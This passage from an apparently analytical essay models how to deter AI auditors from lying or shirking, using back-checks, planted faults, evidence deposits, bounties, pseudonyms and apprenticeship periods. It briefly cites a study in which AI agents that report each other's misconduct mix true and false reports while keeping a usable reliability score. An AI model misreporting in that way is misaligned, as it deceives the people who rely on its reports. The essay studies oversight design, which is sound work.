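If an overseer waits for the report before deciding whether to check the audit, its threat to check is not credible. Most projects that pass are good, so checking seems hardly worthwhile. The auditor anticipates this and makes less effort. Committing to checks in advance solves the problem, but the overseer can't then concentrate on the reports that look wrong.

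For example, suppose that L/k is 0.8, and that the overseer's loss from a bad project is also 0.8 times its own cost parameter. Solving the model's equations for these values gives the following results:

- An overseer with no private information that decides afterwards learns the truth about 37% of the projects that pass, and the auditor catches 15% of bad projects.
- An overseer that commits in advance learns the truth about 48%, and the auditor catches 19%.
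- An overseer that decides afterwards but already has perfect private information uncovers 80% of the bad projects that pass, and the auditor catches 32%.

Judgement is therefore better than commitment only if the overseer's information is good enough. Gao and colleagues also find that commitment becomes relatively more attractive when checking is expensive. A new overseer of AI auditors would have expensive checks and little knowledge of which auditors cut corners, so it should probably begin with a fixed rate of random checks. The overseer would need a protected budget, because several years without a scandal would make the checks look like a waste of money.

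The auditor in this model may be lazy, but it always reports its findings truthfully, so the argument applies best to auditors that skip work. Deterring an auditor that sells a false report may take far more checking, depending on the size of the bribe.

### When auditors share tools or data

A second opinion is worth less if the second auditor tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, study this problem for audits that AI systems help to carry out. If n auditors' errors have a correlation of ρ, the panel is worth only

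n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent auditors. They cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, no number of extra judges would be worth more than 2.3 independent ones.

Suppose each of two auditors misses 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, both miss a given fault 1% of the time. At a correlation of 0.44, both miss it about 5% of the time, so the second auditor misses half of what the first one missed. The judges in the study scored AI outputs rather than conducting audits, so the correlation between real auditors could be quite different. But two human teams that use the same AI model to read thousands of transcripts could easily miss the same faults. Two teams that rely on files the developer chose will both miss whatever the developer left out.

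Sharing tools can help expose a lie. If a back-checker runs exactly the same test on the same saved model, it should get nearly the same score, and a large difference is hard to explain innocently. A matching score is good evidence that the first auditor reported the test honestly, but little evidence that the test itself was any good. An oversight body would therefore want to repeat some tests exactly to check honesty, and use different methods and tools elsewhere to check the audit's conclusion.

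### Planted faults

An overseer can also test an auditor by secretly introducing a problem the auditor ought to find and checking whether the auditor reports it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman for a test like this, in which the overseer makes changes at random. They thought back-checks were a good substitute in Gujarat, because pollution varies without the overseer changing anything.

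The overseer could arrange for the auditor to receive a copy of the model altered so that it no longer gets one of the developer's published test scores. If the auditor still reported the published score, that would show it had copied the number instead of repeating the test. To catch an auditor that hides bad findings, the overseer could plant a damaging document and use access logs to confirm that the auditor opened it.

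Planting faults to test an auditor requires help from a few of the developer's employees, who might warn the auditor. The faults also have to stay out of any system that customers use. An auditor that misses a planted fault may have been unlucky or unskilled rather than dishonest. Suppose 5% of auditors skip the relevant work and always miss the fault, while the others miss it 10% of the time. After one miss, there is a 34% chance that the auditor skipped the work. After two, the chance is 84%, and after three it is 98%. These figures assume that an honest auditor's misses are independent. If an honest auditor could have a persistent blind spot, repeated misses would be weaker evidence that the auditor skipped the work.

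### Records, insiders and later incidents

Preserved evidence lets an investigator reopen an audit after the model is no longer in use. The developer and auditor would deposit the saved model, test questions, answers, working notes and correspondence with someone neither of them controls. If the model is too sensitive to hand over, they could deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. The developer would still have to keep the file itself, and could destroy it, as Andersen's employees destroyed documents related to Enron.

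Brundage and colleagues also suggest that auditors write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results. Readers could then compare the final report with this plan and see whether the auditor had dropped an embarrassing test.

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade records by who could have falsified them. A system's own account of what it did is the weakest evidence. Ordinary logs are better, but whoever operates the system can rewrite them. Signed records with an outside witness reveal later changes, though the provider could have invented the records in the first place. Preventing such fabrication requires secure hardware that certifies which software produced the records. Even a genuine record may be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a register of web pages in which 82 addresses had to be excluded because the software might have read only part of each page.

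Routine records can be especially useful. If an auditor reports 5,000 test runs but the developer's logs show only 200 from the auditor's account, the auditor can hardly explain the gap as a difference of judgement. A developer that wanted the false report would not volunteer those logs, so they should go into the deposit automatically.

Insiders can provide direct evidence of what the auditor knew, which repeated tests cannot. An employee might, for example, have a message telling the team to remove a finding. Brundage and colleagues suggest bounties for whistleblowers who reveal that a developer has deceived its auditors, and the same idea could apply to the auditors' own staff. The bounty would have to compensate for a lost career, since most people in the field know each other. Even an anonymous report may identify its source if only two people know about the lie. Bounties also encourage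 false accusations, so an investigator needs documents as well as testimony.

An overseer can learn more from later incidents by comparing them with many of an auditor's attestations at once. Suppose an auditor has signed 100 attestations that each put the chance of an incident at 1%. If these were accurate and the incidents independent, five or more incidents would occur only about 0.3% of the time. If the true risk were 10%, they would occur about 98% of the time. But an auditor of AI systems may take decades to sign 100 comparable attestations, and a single flaw shared by many models could cause several incidents. The comparison is more practical for minor failures, such as users getting past a safeguard, because they happen often enough to estimate a rate.

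### The trouble with paying for faults found

A government that wants auditors to find more problems might reward them for each unsafe company they catch. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) shows how this could destroy the market for good audits.

The model has 50 AI companies and 50 auditors. An auditor can pay 1 unit for good tools, which detect unsafe behaviour 60% of the time, or go without and detect nothing. The government cannot tell which auditors have good tools, but the companies can, and they decide how safely to behave once they know. In the cases of most interest, an auditor with good tools is enough to make a company behave safely.

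Under a bounty, a good auditor then has nobody to catch, so it has spent 1 unit on tools and earns no reward, while a bad auditor spends nothing. Auditors therefore stop buying the tools, and the companies become unsafe again. A larger bounty doesn't help, because a good auditor still finds nothing to claim it for.

Bova recommends paying every auditor and taking the money back if the government discovers unsafe behaviour that the auditor missed. With a payment of 1.2 units, a good auditor whose client behaves safely makes a profit of 0.2. A bad auditor whose client is unsafe loses the payment and makes nothing. Auditors therefore profit from buying good tools, provided the government notices what they miss, so the scheme still requires someone to discover bad audits and gives that task to the government.

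The model addresses auditors' effort, not their honesty, but a bounty could also tempt a dishonest auditor to invent faults. Paying auditors for accuracy in Gujarat avoided both problems, because an auditor could earn the full bonus by correctly reporting that a plant was clean.

### Separating lies from mistakes

A large discrepancy between two audits does not prove that an auditor lied. Suppose an AI model answers half of 200 test questions correctly, with some chance involved in each answer. Two honest runs of the test would often differ by 5 percentage points. A difference of 20 points would be about four standard errors, too large to attribute to chance, but the two auditors might still have set up the test differently.

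A reasonable standard would require the investigator to show that a specific statement in the report was false, misleading or unsupported by the work done, and that the auditor knew this when it signed. Claims about what work was done are the easiest to judge, because an auditor knows whether it ran a test or interviewed an employee. Proving that the auditor deliberately left out or softened a finding usually requires drafts, messages or a witness. A broad judgement such as "the risk is low" should never be treated as dishonest just because it was wrong. The investigator would need evidence that the auditor believed something else.

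A pattern of errors can sometimes replace direct evidence that an auditor knew its report was false. In Gujarat, the false readings clustered just below the legal limit, where they helped the client without attracting attention. The same audit firms reported higher pollution at plants in the reformed system than at plants under the old rules. Incompetence would not explain either fact. But the researchers had thousands of readings, while an AI auditor may have issued only a few reports, and one favourable error would prove very little.

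The standard of proof can also depend on the penalty. An unexplained discrepancy might justify more back-checks, but withdrawing accreditation or seizing a bond should require proof of dishonesty.

### How honest auditors respond to unfair punishment

A lower standard of proof catches more dishonest auditors but punishes more honest ones. Suppose 5% of reports are dishonest, and an oversight body checks every report with a method that flags 60% of the dishonest ones and 5% of the honest ones. About 61% of the flagged reports would then be honest.

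If every flag cost the example auditor $3.6 million, an honest auditor signing three reports a year would expect to lose $540,000 annually, more than its entire rent of $500,000. It would do better to leave the trade. Dishonest auditors, who also collect bribes, would have more reason to stay. Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors' false-alarm rates reported alongside their detection rates, since anyone can catch every fault by flagging everything. Both rates should also be reported for whoever checks the auditors.

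Honest auditors who stay will try to avoid the clients most likely to get them into trouble. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors, who usually have much less money than developers, could reasonably refuse to examine the highest-risk systems if they faced large legal claims. They suggest limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice. Bova's model has a similar danger. If companies stay unsafe whatever the auditor does, even a good auditor keeps its payment only 36% of the time and loses about 0.57 units on average.

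Other auditors will protect themselves by hedging. If an auditor writes only that it "found no conclusive evidence of serious risk within the scope of this review", the statement is almost impossible to prove false, but it is also of little use to a hospital or insurer. If overseers punish only missed dangers, auditors will also have a reason to exaggerate dangers. If overseers judge auditors by how often they agree with each other, an auditor with an unusual but correct finding will be tempted to leave it out. To make hedging harder, an oversight body could require each report to list the tests performed, their results and a numerical estimate of the risk. It would then punish false statements about the tests, and judge the estimates only over many reports.

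## Identifiable auditors and the problem of new names

Even if an investigator proves that an auditor lied, the auditor loses future work only if people recognise it when it next offers its services. If it could reopen under another name without anybody noticing, it would have little reason to fear exposure.

### The cost of starting again

Let K be the re-entry cost, which is what an exposed auditor must spend, in money and lost earnings, to rebuild its business under a new name. The auditor can keep its old name and lose s·V, or take a new name and pay K. It will choose the cheaper option, so the deterrence condition becomes

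G ≤ p·min(s·V, K)

In the running example, a 30% chance of losing $3.6 million, or an expected loss of $1.08 million, was just enough to deter a lie worth $1 million. Now suppose the auditor could start again under a new name for $1.6 million, about what it would lose in four years without rent. The expected loss falls to $0.48 million, so lying is profitable again. Deterring the lie would then require a discovery probability of about 63% or a re-entry cost of about $3.3 million.

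Paying auditors more doesn't deter dishonest ones from starting over under a new name unless it also makes re-entry more expensive. Higher pay does that if a new auditor has to wait years for well-paid work, but not if re-entry takes only a registration fee and a new website.

Deterrence can work even if changing names sometimes lets an auditor escape its reputation. Suppose there is an even chance that someone connects the new name with the old one and the auditor loses the $3.6 million anyway. Changing names would then cost $3.4 million on average, and the expected loss from lying would be $1.02 million, just enough to deter it. AI auditing is a small enough field today that people would probably make the connection. That protection will weaken as the field grows, and Brundage and colleagues want it to grow fast.

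### Why cheap names make people distrust newcomers

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes what happens to communities such as internet forums and auction sites when members can freely change their names. In one case it describes, a woman invented an eating disorder to win sympathy in an online support group. When the group found her out, she moved on to other groups with new stories.

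In their model, players meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can see what each name has done before. After every round, some players leave and newcomers replace them.

If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who misbehaved in the last round, so nobody gains by cheating. But if players can easily take new names, one can cheat, collect the extra point and return as a newcomer whom everybody treats well. The players could agree to stop cooperating forever as soon as anyone cheats, but then one malicious player or one mistaken keystroke would end cooperation for everyone.

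The remedy that still works despite such accidents is to put newcomers at a disadvantage. Veterans cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers accept this because they will soon be veterans. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues". If a tenth of the players leave each round, veterans must cheat newcomers in about 58% of rounds, and the average payoff falls by about 5%. They prove that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes.

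New auditors could serve a probation period with low fees, minor jobs or extra supervision, all of which raise K. Honest newcomers would have to serve it too, because nobody can tell them apart from an exposed auditor with a new name. Established auditors would be exempt and might benefit from having fewer competitors, so a regulator should be a little suspicious if they lobby for long probation periods.

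An entry fee also raises K, but a fee large enough to deter wealthy participants from cheating may exclude poor ones. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, wealthy players value a given sum of money only a hundredth as much as poor players do. To stop a wealthy player from cheating, the fee would have to be worth more than 100 points to a poor player, who can expect to earn only about 10 points in total. A fee large enough to deter a global consulting firm from cheating would likewise keep out many university labs.

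### People, firms and lead auditors

A firm usually has more future work to lose than any one person does, but the person who lied may bear little of the firm's loss. Suppose the lead evaluator at the example firm owns 5% of it. Exposure would cost the firm $3.6 million, of which the evaluator's share is $180,000, or an expected $54,000 given a 30% chance of discovery. If the evaluator could get an equally good job elsewhere, a developer could easily offer more than that.

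Staff can also move to other firms when a disgraced firm closes, as they did at ChuoAoyama's successor, Misuzu. This is fair to those who did nothing wrong, but dishonest staff also escape the consequences if nobody records who did what.

A penalty on a person still applies when that person changes employer. The FRC (2020), the UK's audit regulator, permanently banned the partner who led the 2014 audit of the drinks company Conviviality from signing audit reports at any accounting firm.

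Individuals also have weaknesses as guarantors. They retire, which brings back the problem of auditors who plan to leave the trade. They earn less than a firm, and one person cannot check everything in a large audit. It therefore makes sense to put both the individual's and the firm's names at risk, which gives the individual a reason not to lie and the firm a reason to watch that individual.

Responsibility is harder to assign when several organisations share an audit, as Brundage and colleagues recommend when no single auditor has all the necessary expertise. If only the lead auditor is named, a subcontractor can work dishonestly for one lead auditor after another without readers learning its name. But if the lead auditor can blame its subcontractors, it can hire one to lie on its behalf.

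US accounting rules address both problems. According to the SEC order approving the rule, the accounting firm must file Form AP for every audit of a listed company, giving the name and ID of the partner in charge. The form goes to the PCAOB, the body that inspects these firms. The PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* says the form also names any other accounting firm that did at least 5% of the work. If the lead auditor names other firms in the audit report itself, it must name all those that the form requires and accept responsibility for their work, according to extracts published by the training company Surgent.

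A 5% threshold might be too high for AI audits, because a subcontractor that did 3% of the work could have run the one test the conclusion depends on.

### Reputations for sale

A firm's name can also outlast the people who made it trustworthy. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, models firms whose only asset is their name. Customers cannot see when a firm changes hands, so good names are worth money to buyers, and firms trade them. Tadelis shows that no equilibrium exists in which only good firms buy good names, so some pass to worse owners.

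This also lets an exposed auditor return to the trade by secretly buying a respected firm instead of building up a new one. K can therefore be no higher than the price of a good name. A long probation period for new auditors would raise that price but would not prevent the sale.

On the other hand, an auditor that can sell its name has a reason to stay honest until it retires. In the running example, an auditor with three years left had future rent worth only $1.2 million. If it could sell the firm for the full value of the rent after those three years, it would again have $4.5 million at stake. Friedman and Resnick cite a later paper by Tadelis that makes this kind of argument. Filipovich (2000) finds the opposite in several other models, where trade in names does not improve the quality of what people sell and can make it worse.

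Auditors could reduce the danger by disclosing changes of ownership and senior staff. A name change does little harm if everyone knows about it, as they did when ChuoAoyama became Misuzu. Most AI auditors are young organisations, and some are taking on investors, so changes of ownership are likely.

### Evidence from named accountants

In the UK, the partner leading an audit has had to sign the report personally for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared the first year under this rule with the period before it. Abnormal accruals fell. These are accounting adjustments that a company's ordinary business does not seem to explain and that managers can use to make profits look better. Companies also became less likely to meet an earnings threshold, auditors expressed reservations in more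 of their reports, and audit fees rose. Comparisons with companies in the US and other European countries generally suggested that UK audits had improved.

Later studies of the same rule are less encouraging, and researchers disagree even about the direction of its effect. Liu (2020), in *Real and accrual-based earnings management*, reproduced the fall in abnormal accruals but found no significant change among companies that had met or narrowly beaten an earnings target, the ones most likely to have manipulated their figures. *The facade of accountability* (2025) compares UK companies with those in four European markets that had introduced signatures earlier, and finds that manipulation increased after the UK rule.

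The US adopted a weaker rule after accounting firms objected that signatures would expose partners to lawsuits. Since 31 January 2017, the PCAOB has published partners' names from Form AP on its website, but the audit report still needs only the firm's signature. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham et al., 2019) covers the rule's first year. In a simple comparison with the year before, abnormal accruals and the estimated likelihood of misstated accounts both fell, but a third measure of audit quality got worse.

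They then compared these companies with two control groups. Companies in the first had already been naming their audit partners at shareholder meetings, and companies in the second had received their audit reports shortly before the rule took effect. Eight of nine measures of audit quality showed no significant effect. The ninth showed that companies recognised bad news in their accounts sooner. Fees rose by about 4% relative to the first control group but not the second.

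Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found that audit quality and fees rose in the first year of the US rule. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that an earlier version of that paper relied on comparisons with previous years, so its results could reflect a general trend rather than an effect of the rule.

The difference between the UK and US results is probably not due to chance alone. Carcello and Li estimated that the UK rule reduced abnormal accruals by 0.041 relative to a control group. For the US, the 95% confidence interval against the first control group ran from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014, so even the largest reduction in that interval is less than half the UK estimate.

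Cunningham and colleagues suggest two explanations: American partners do not personally sign the report, and they were already under heavy pressure from lawsuits and PCAOB inspections. The UK, by contrast, prohibits class actions. If the second explanation is right, naming individuals could matter more in AI auditing, which has no equivalent of the PCAOB. That is a reason to try it, but the UK results are disputed and give little reason to expect a large effect. All these studies also measure audit quality mainly by the quality of companies' accounts, so they cannot show whether naming partners makes them work harder or lie less.

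The evidence is better that people use the names once something has gone wrong. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024) summarises a study of US companies that had to correct their published accounts. When one company announced a correction, shares in its audit partner's other clients did 0.86 percentage points worse than those of other companies affected by the news. The effect was larger for more serious corrections. The researchers argue that studies of a disclosure rule's first year can miss its benefits, because names become more useful as information about each partner accumulates. A fall in a client's share price does not directly hurt the partner, but it gives clients a reason to avoid a partner with a bad record.

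Naming individuals can also have unwanted effects. In a model by Deng, Kim and Ye, named partners cut their fees aggressively to advance their careers, which would reduce the rent that keeps auditors honest. Cunningham and colleagues cite another model in which named partners collect more evidence and report more cautiously than is ideal.

### What AI audit reports disclose about their authors

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems, some by developers and some by outside organisations. Twelve gave some information about the evaluators' expertise, but only three covered their background. The eight that gave neither included one each from METR, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute. These organisations risked their own reputations, but readers could learn little about the people who did the work. If a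 developer mentions outside testers without naming them or their organisation, the testers have no reputation with readers to lose.

Staufer and colleagues propose that every report include an "audit card", a standard summary of who the auditors were, what they examined and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The card should cover the auditors' expertise and track record, but it may describe their backgrounds anonymously and as a group to protect their privacy.

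An anonymous card might state that five people did the audit and that they had an average of six years' experience in computer security. That would help a reader judge the team's competence and interpret the audit. But the card could look exactly the same if one of the five had signed a false report at another firm, so anonymous cards don't make it harder for a dishonest person to start again.

### The case for anonymity

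An evaluator who criticises a developer may never get a job there, or perhaps at its partners. If a report delays a popular product or spoils a stock-market listing, angry customers or investors may harass the people who wrote it. Criminals or a foreign intelligence service might threaten an evaluator to get a false report, but only if they can identify the evaluator. Such threats would be especially serious for auditors checking an agreement between rival governments.

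Let R be the expected cost of retaliation for an honest report. Honesty then pays when

G + R ≤ p·min(s·V, K)

If the auditor in the running example cannot cheaply change its name, the expected loss from lying exceeds the gain by only $80,000. Lying would therefore pay if the auditor expected honesty to cost it $100,000 in retaliation. Complete anonymity could remove that cost, but if it also let an exposed auditor return under a new name for $1.6 million, it would reduce the expected loss from lying by $600,000 and make this auditor less trustworthy overall.

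Anonymity also cannot protect auditors from people who already know who they are. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part in its assessment, so leaving their names out of the report would protect them from strangers but not from OpenAI.

### An identity known to an overseer

Friedman and Resnick suggest a compromise they call "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. A trusted intermediary checks each person's real identity, gives them a single pseudonym and promises not to reveal who is behind it. People can then build a reputation under their pseudonym, but they cannot abandon it and return under a new one.

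An overseer of AI auditors could do the same. Each report would carry the name of the firm and the pseudonyms of the people who led the work. If the overseer established that one of them had lied, it would cancel that person's pseudonym and refuse to issue another. The pseudonyms would have to belong to people rather than firms, because anyone can register a new company cheaply. Firms would also have to tell the overseer who owns and runs them, so that someone it had banned could not secretly buy a respected auditor.

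Friedman and Resnick also describe a cryptographic method that prevents even the intermediary from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. They compare it to an envelope containing carbon paper. The applicant writes a pseudonym on a letter, seals the letter in the envelope and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before and then signs the envelope without opening it, and the carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter. An overseer of auditors probably shouldn't use this method, because it needs to know who worked on each audit to check whether those people own shares in the developer or have applied for a job there.

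Pseudonyms would be fairly easy to see through in such a small field. If "Auditor 12" had tested the biological knowledge of three developers' models in one spring, insiders could probably guess who it was. The overseer could issue each person separate pseudonyms for different kinds of work, but then readers could not connect a bad record in one kind to the same person's work in another. It could instead publish no pseudonyms and confirm only that nobody on the team has been struck off. That would reveal less, but readers would have to rely on the overseer's willingness to punish people. In either case, the overseer's list of real names would be an obvious target for hackers and spies.

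This compromise would work best for back-checkers. A lead auditor has to interview the developer's staff, so they can't be anonymous to the developer. A back-checker who only re-runs tests on a saved copy of the model doesn't have to meet the staff, so the overseer could hide the back-checker's identity from the developer as well as the public.

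## Apprenticeship periods for new auditors

Friedman and Resnick found that a community whose members can easily change names has to make newcomers earn full standing. New auditors could do this through an apprenticeship, a period of supervised work they must complete before signing attestations on their own. An apprenticeship gives a new auditor a track record, meaning a list of its past audits and what people later learned about their accuracy. It also makes it harder for an auditor to escape a bad reputation by starting over under a new name.

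### What an apprenticeship adds to the cost of a new start

Suppose someone exposes the example auditor as dishonest, and it reopens under a new name. It then has to serve two years as an apprentice. Each year it gives up its usual rent of $0.5 million and spends $0.3 million on training and supervision, so its re-entry cost is

K = 2 × ($0.5 million + $0.3 million) = $1.6 million

That is less than half of the $3.3 million (G/p) needed to deter a lie worth $1 million when the chance of discovery is 30%. At $0.8 million a year, an apprenticeship would have to last a little over four years to deter the lie by itself.

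Even four years is an underestimate, because it doesn't discount future costs. With the running example's discount factor of 0.9, two years of apprenticeship cost only $1.37 million in present value, and K takes almost six years to reach $3.3 million. Once K passes the $3.6 million that the auditor would lose by keeping its old name, a longer apprenticeship adds no deterrence. If the discovery probability is only 0.1, no length of apprenticeship deters the lie.

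A two-year apprenticeship can still be enough if a returning auditor has at least a 48% chance of being recognised and losing the $3.6 million anyway.

The requirement has to cover firms as well as people. Otherwise a firm exposed as dishonest could register a new company, hire lead auditors who have already qualified, and carry on as before. An overseer could require an established firm to co-sign a new firm's first few reports, regardless of who works at the new firm.

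An apprenticeship is a weaker barrier to someone who becomes an auditor only to sell one false report and leave. That person has no rent to give up, so a two-year apprenticeship costs them only the $0.6 million of training.

### From running tests to signing reports

An apprentice could move through four stages:

1. **Limited technical tasks.** The apprentice re-runs tests on a saved model or reads transcripts. Other people can repeat this work exactly, so it is cheap to check.
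2. **Supervised audit work.** The apprentice helps choose tests, interviews the developer's staff and drafts findings. An overseer back-checks this work much more often than it would back-check an established auditor's.
3. **Co-signature.** The apprentice signs the report with a lead auditor, and both are responsible for all of it.
4. **Lead auditor.** The auditor signs alone, at first only for audits at the lowest assurance level.

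For the first stage, Brundage and colleagues would let people without accreditation take part in audits in restricted roles such as technical analysis. Their proposed accreditation programme has a basic tier covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with endorsements in specialties such as biosecurity or alignment. It could also accredit organisations, based on their qualified staff and quality controls. The tiers are based on knowledge and skill, so the programme would also need a minimum period of service to make re-entry difficult.

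Promotion in one specialty shouldn't carry over to all the others. For example, an organisation qualified to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms should not automatically be allowed to assess a company's cyber capabilities (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*).

Software protocols already limit newcomers' influence in a similar way. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) describes a system in which auditors vote on whether add-ons for AI models are safe. A new auditor starts with a reputation score of 100 out of 1,000, and its vote counts in proportion to its score. Scores also decay over time, so an auditor cannot rely forever on past good work.

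Tiers also let an overseer penalize an auditor without expelling it. In *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, operators in higher tiers earn a rent, and misconduct can send them back to a lower tier. An AI auditor with an unexplained discrepancy in its work could lose the right to sign alone for a year, even if the evidence did not prove that it lied.

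### Accountants and management-system auditors

Apprenticeship is normal in financial auditing. In the US, certified public accountants (CPAs) must pass an exam and gain professional experience. *New CPA Licensure Pathways and CPA Mobility* (Liger-Burton, 2025) describes the three routes to a license in the model law that states can adopt. Candidates need one year of experience if they have a graduate degree in accounting, or a bachelor's degree and 30 extra credit hours, and two years if they have only a bachelor's degree.

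AI has a closer precedent in ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), a standard for bodies that certify AI management systems. Such a system is the set of policies and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI, so a certificate does not mean that a particular model is safe. Individuals can also be certified in the same field, for example through PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor* certificate.

| Scheme | To qualify | To lead an audit or sign the report |
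|---|---|---|
| CPA, under the model law | Exam; one or two years' experience, which a licensed accountant must verify | Competence in that type of work, as defined by professional standards |
| Auditor under ISO/IEC 42006 | Four years' work in IT or data protection and one year related to AI; 24 hours of training; ten audit days or three audits, with supervision | An active part in every stage of three audits, supervised by an experienced auditor |
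| PECB certificate | Not applicable, as this certificate is for lead auditors | Exam; five years' work, two of them on AI management systems; 300 hours of auditing |

The accounting rule does not require an apprenticeship in auditing itself. NASBA's model law, the *Uniform Accountancy Act* (2025), accepts experience in tax, consulting or general accounting, gained in government, industry, academia or public practice, so a new CPA may never have worked on an audit. The separate competence requirement for people who supervise audits or sign reports fills that gap.

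The ISO/IEC standard is more specific about auditing, but it would do little to stop an exposed auditor from starting again. Someone who already had the required work experience could probably complete the training and supervised audits within months. At $0.8 million a year, six months would make K only $0.4 million. The standard is meant to ensure competence, so an overseer that copied it could not assume that it had also dealt with dishonest auditors changing their names.

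California's new registration law sets an even lower barrier. From 2029, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law must register with the state. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* lists what applicants must provide, including contact details, a description of their services, a standard operating procedure and any certifications they hold. None of the listed items requires years of supervised work.

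### What a clean record proves

Suppose a hospital thinks there is an 80% chance that a new auditor is honest, and wants to be 95% sure before relying on its reports. A dishonest auditor lies in a share λ of its audits, and each false audit has a probability p of being discovered. An audit by a dishonest auditor therefore leaves its record clean with probability 1 − λp. To keep the sum simple, assume that nobody ever wrongly accuses an honest auditor. By Bayes' rule, the odds of honesty after n clean audits are

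4/(1 − λp)ⁿ to 1

The hospital needs odds of 19 to 1. The number of clean audits this takes depends on how often the dishonest auditor lies and how likely discovery is:

| Chance of discovering a false audit | Clean audits needed if a dishonest auditor always lies | Clean audits needed if it lies in one audit in five |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31 | 156 |
| 30% | 5 | 26 |
| 80% | 1 | 9 |

If only 5% of false audits come to light, an auditor that writes three reports a year would need more than a decade to satisfy the hospital in the better case and 52 years in the worse case. Twelve clean audits over four years would raise the hospital's confidence from 80% to at most 88%. A clean record is therefore weak evidence today, and a longer apprenticeship without better checking would not make it much stronger.

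Back-checking apprentices heavily would help screen out dishonest auditors. If each lie has an 80% chance of being discovered, nine audits are enough to catch most apprentices who would lie one time in five. Apprentices' early tasks also take the fewest resources to repeat.

But apprentices know they are being watched closely, and nobody is likely to pay much for a false report on a minor product. Suppose a dishonest auditor would lie only for $500,000 or more, and no client would pay that much to falsify a small audit. The auditor will do every small audit honestly, so λ is zero and the odds stay at 4 to 1 even after 100 clean audits. It may not be offered a large bribe until it has qualified to sign the reports that clients would pay that much to falsify.

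An overseer could test whether a new auditor would refuse a large bribe by staging an offer, perhaps by having a cooperating developer hint at a lucrative contract in return for a softer report. But news of such tests would spread quickly in a small field, and an auditor that suspected a test would refuse. One refusal would also be weak evidence that the auditor would refuse a larger offer.

Simple scoring systems can make it easy to use a good record to get one valuable lie believed. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) studies AI agents that report each other's misconduct. Each reporter starts with a reliability score of 2/3, which rises when a report proves valid and falls when one proves false. An agent can mix true and false reports and keep a usable score indefinitely.

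If auditors had such a score, 20 accurate audits would raise it to 96%, and one proven falsehood would then lower it only to 92%. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* would correct this by giving false reports more weight than valid ones. If one falsehood counted as ten, the auditor's score would fall back to its starting value of 2/3. An auditor who knowingly lied about an important system should probably lose more than that, but uneven weights would suit careless errors.

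### Too few auditors, and too few supervisors

The field is already short of auditors. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff and contractors. Head counts can overstate the size of this pool. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) cites a UK government study that found 524 firms selling AI assurance in the UK in 2024, but it also cites a 2022 survey in which only 37% of self-described algorithmic auditing practitioners had ever taken part in an audit.

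Demand for auditors is rising. Illinois's compulsory audits begin in 2028, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that nearly 30 countries support a statement calling for independent evaluations. A four-year apprenticeship that began in January 2027 would not produce its first lead auditors until 2031.

A long apprenticeship also ties up the people who could train others. Suppose there are 20 lead auditors and each can supervise two apprentices at a time. If everyone passes and stays in the field, a two-year apprenticeship gives 60 lead auditors after two years and 180 after four. A four-year apprenticeship gives only 60 after four years.

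New fields struggle to find experienced supervisors. ISO/IEC 42006 requires team leaders to have worked under someone who has done three audits of AI management systems, but the standard for those systems dates only from 2023. For up to two years after the year of publication, it therefore lets candidates substitute three audits of information security systems. AI auditing could similarly accept supervisors from computer security, though they might know little about testing a model for biological knowledge.

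Accounting has faced a shortage of workers too. CFO Dive's *Tracking CPA licensure paths* (2025) reports that more than 40 US states have eased their education rules for CPAs while keeping the experience requirement. Most let candidates replace a fifth year of college with a second year of work. One new graduate called the change a "short-term band-aid fix" and thought firms should pay more instead. Another worried that easier entry would make the work less profitable. Lower profits could also weaken the deterrent against dishonesty, because an auditor who could earn as much in another job loses no income by being disqualified. But if too few people can do the audits, governments will hesitate to disqualify any of them.

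A shortage can also lead to certificates with low standards. In December 2023, a group of researchers and auditors founded an association for algorithmic auditors, which planned to offer training and eventually certification (Semafor, *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing*, 2023). Within months, both it and a privacy association had certificate programmes. In *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* (2024), Faveri, Auld and Renckens warned that competing programmes might lower their standards to sell credentials faster and at lower prices, and wanted governments to set minimum standards.

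There is still no agreement on who should run such a programme. For *Going pro?* (2025), Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 people who work in AI assurance or know it well. The interviewees broadly agreed that practitioners need technical, legal and risk-management knowledge, but disagreed about who should certify them. Kalkar and colleagues report that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet, so an overseer could at first judge only things like expertise and documented procedures, then add requirements as testing methods improve.

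### Supervisors with reasons to be lenient or unfair

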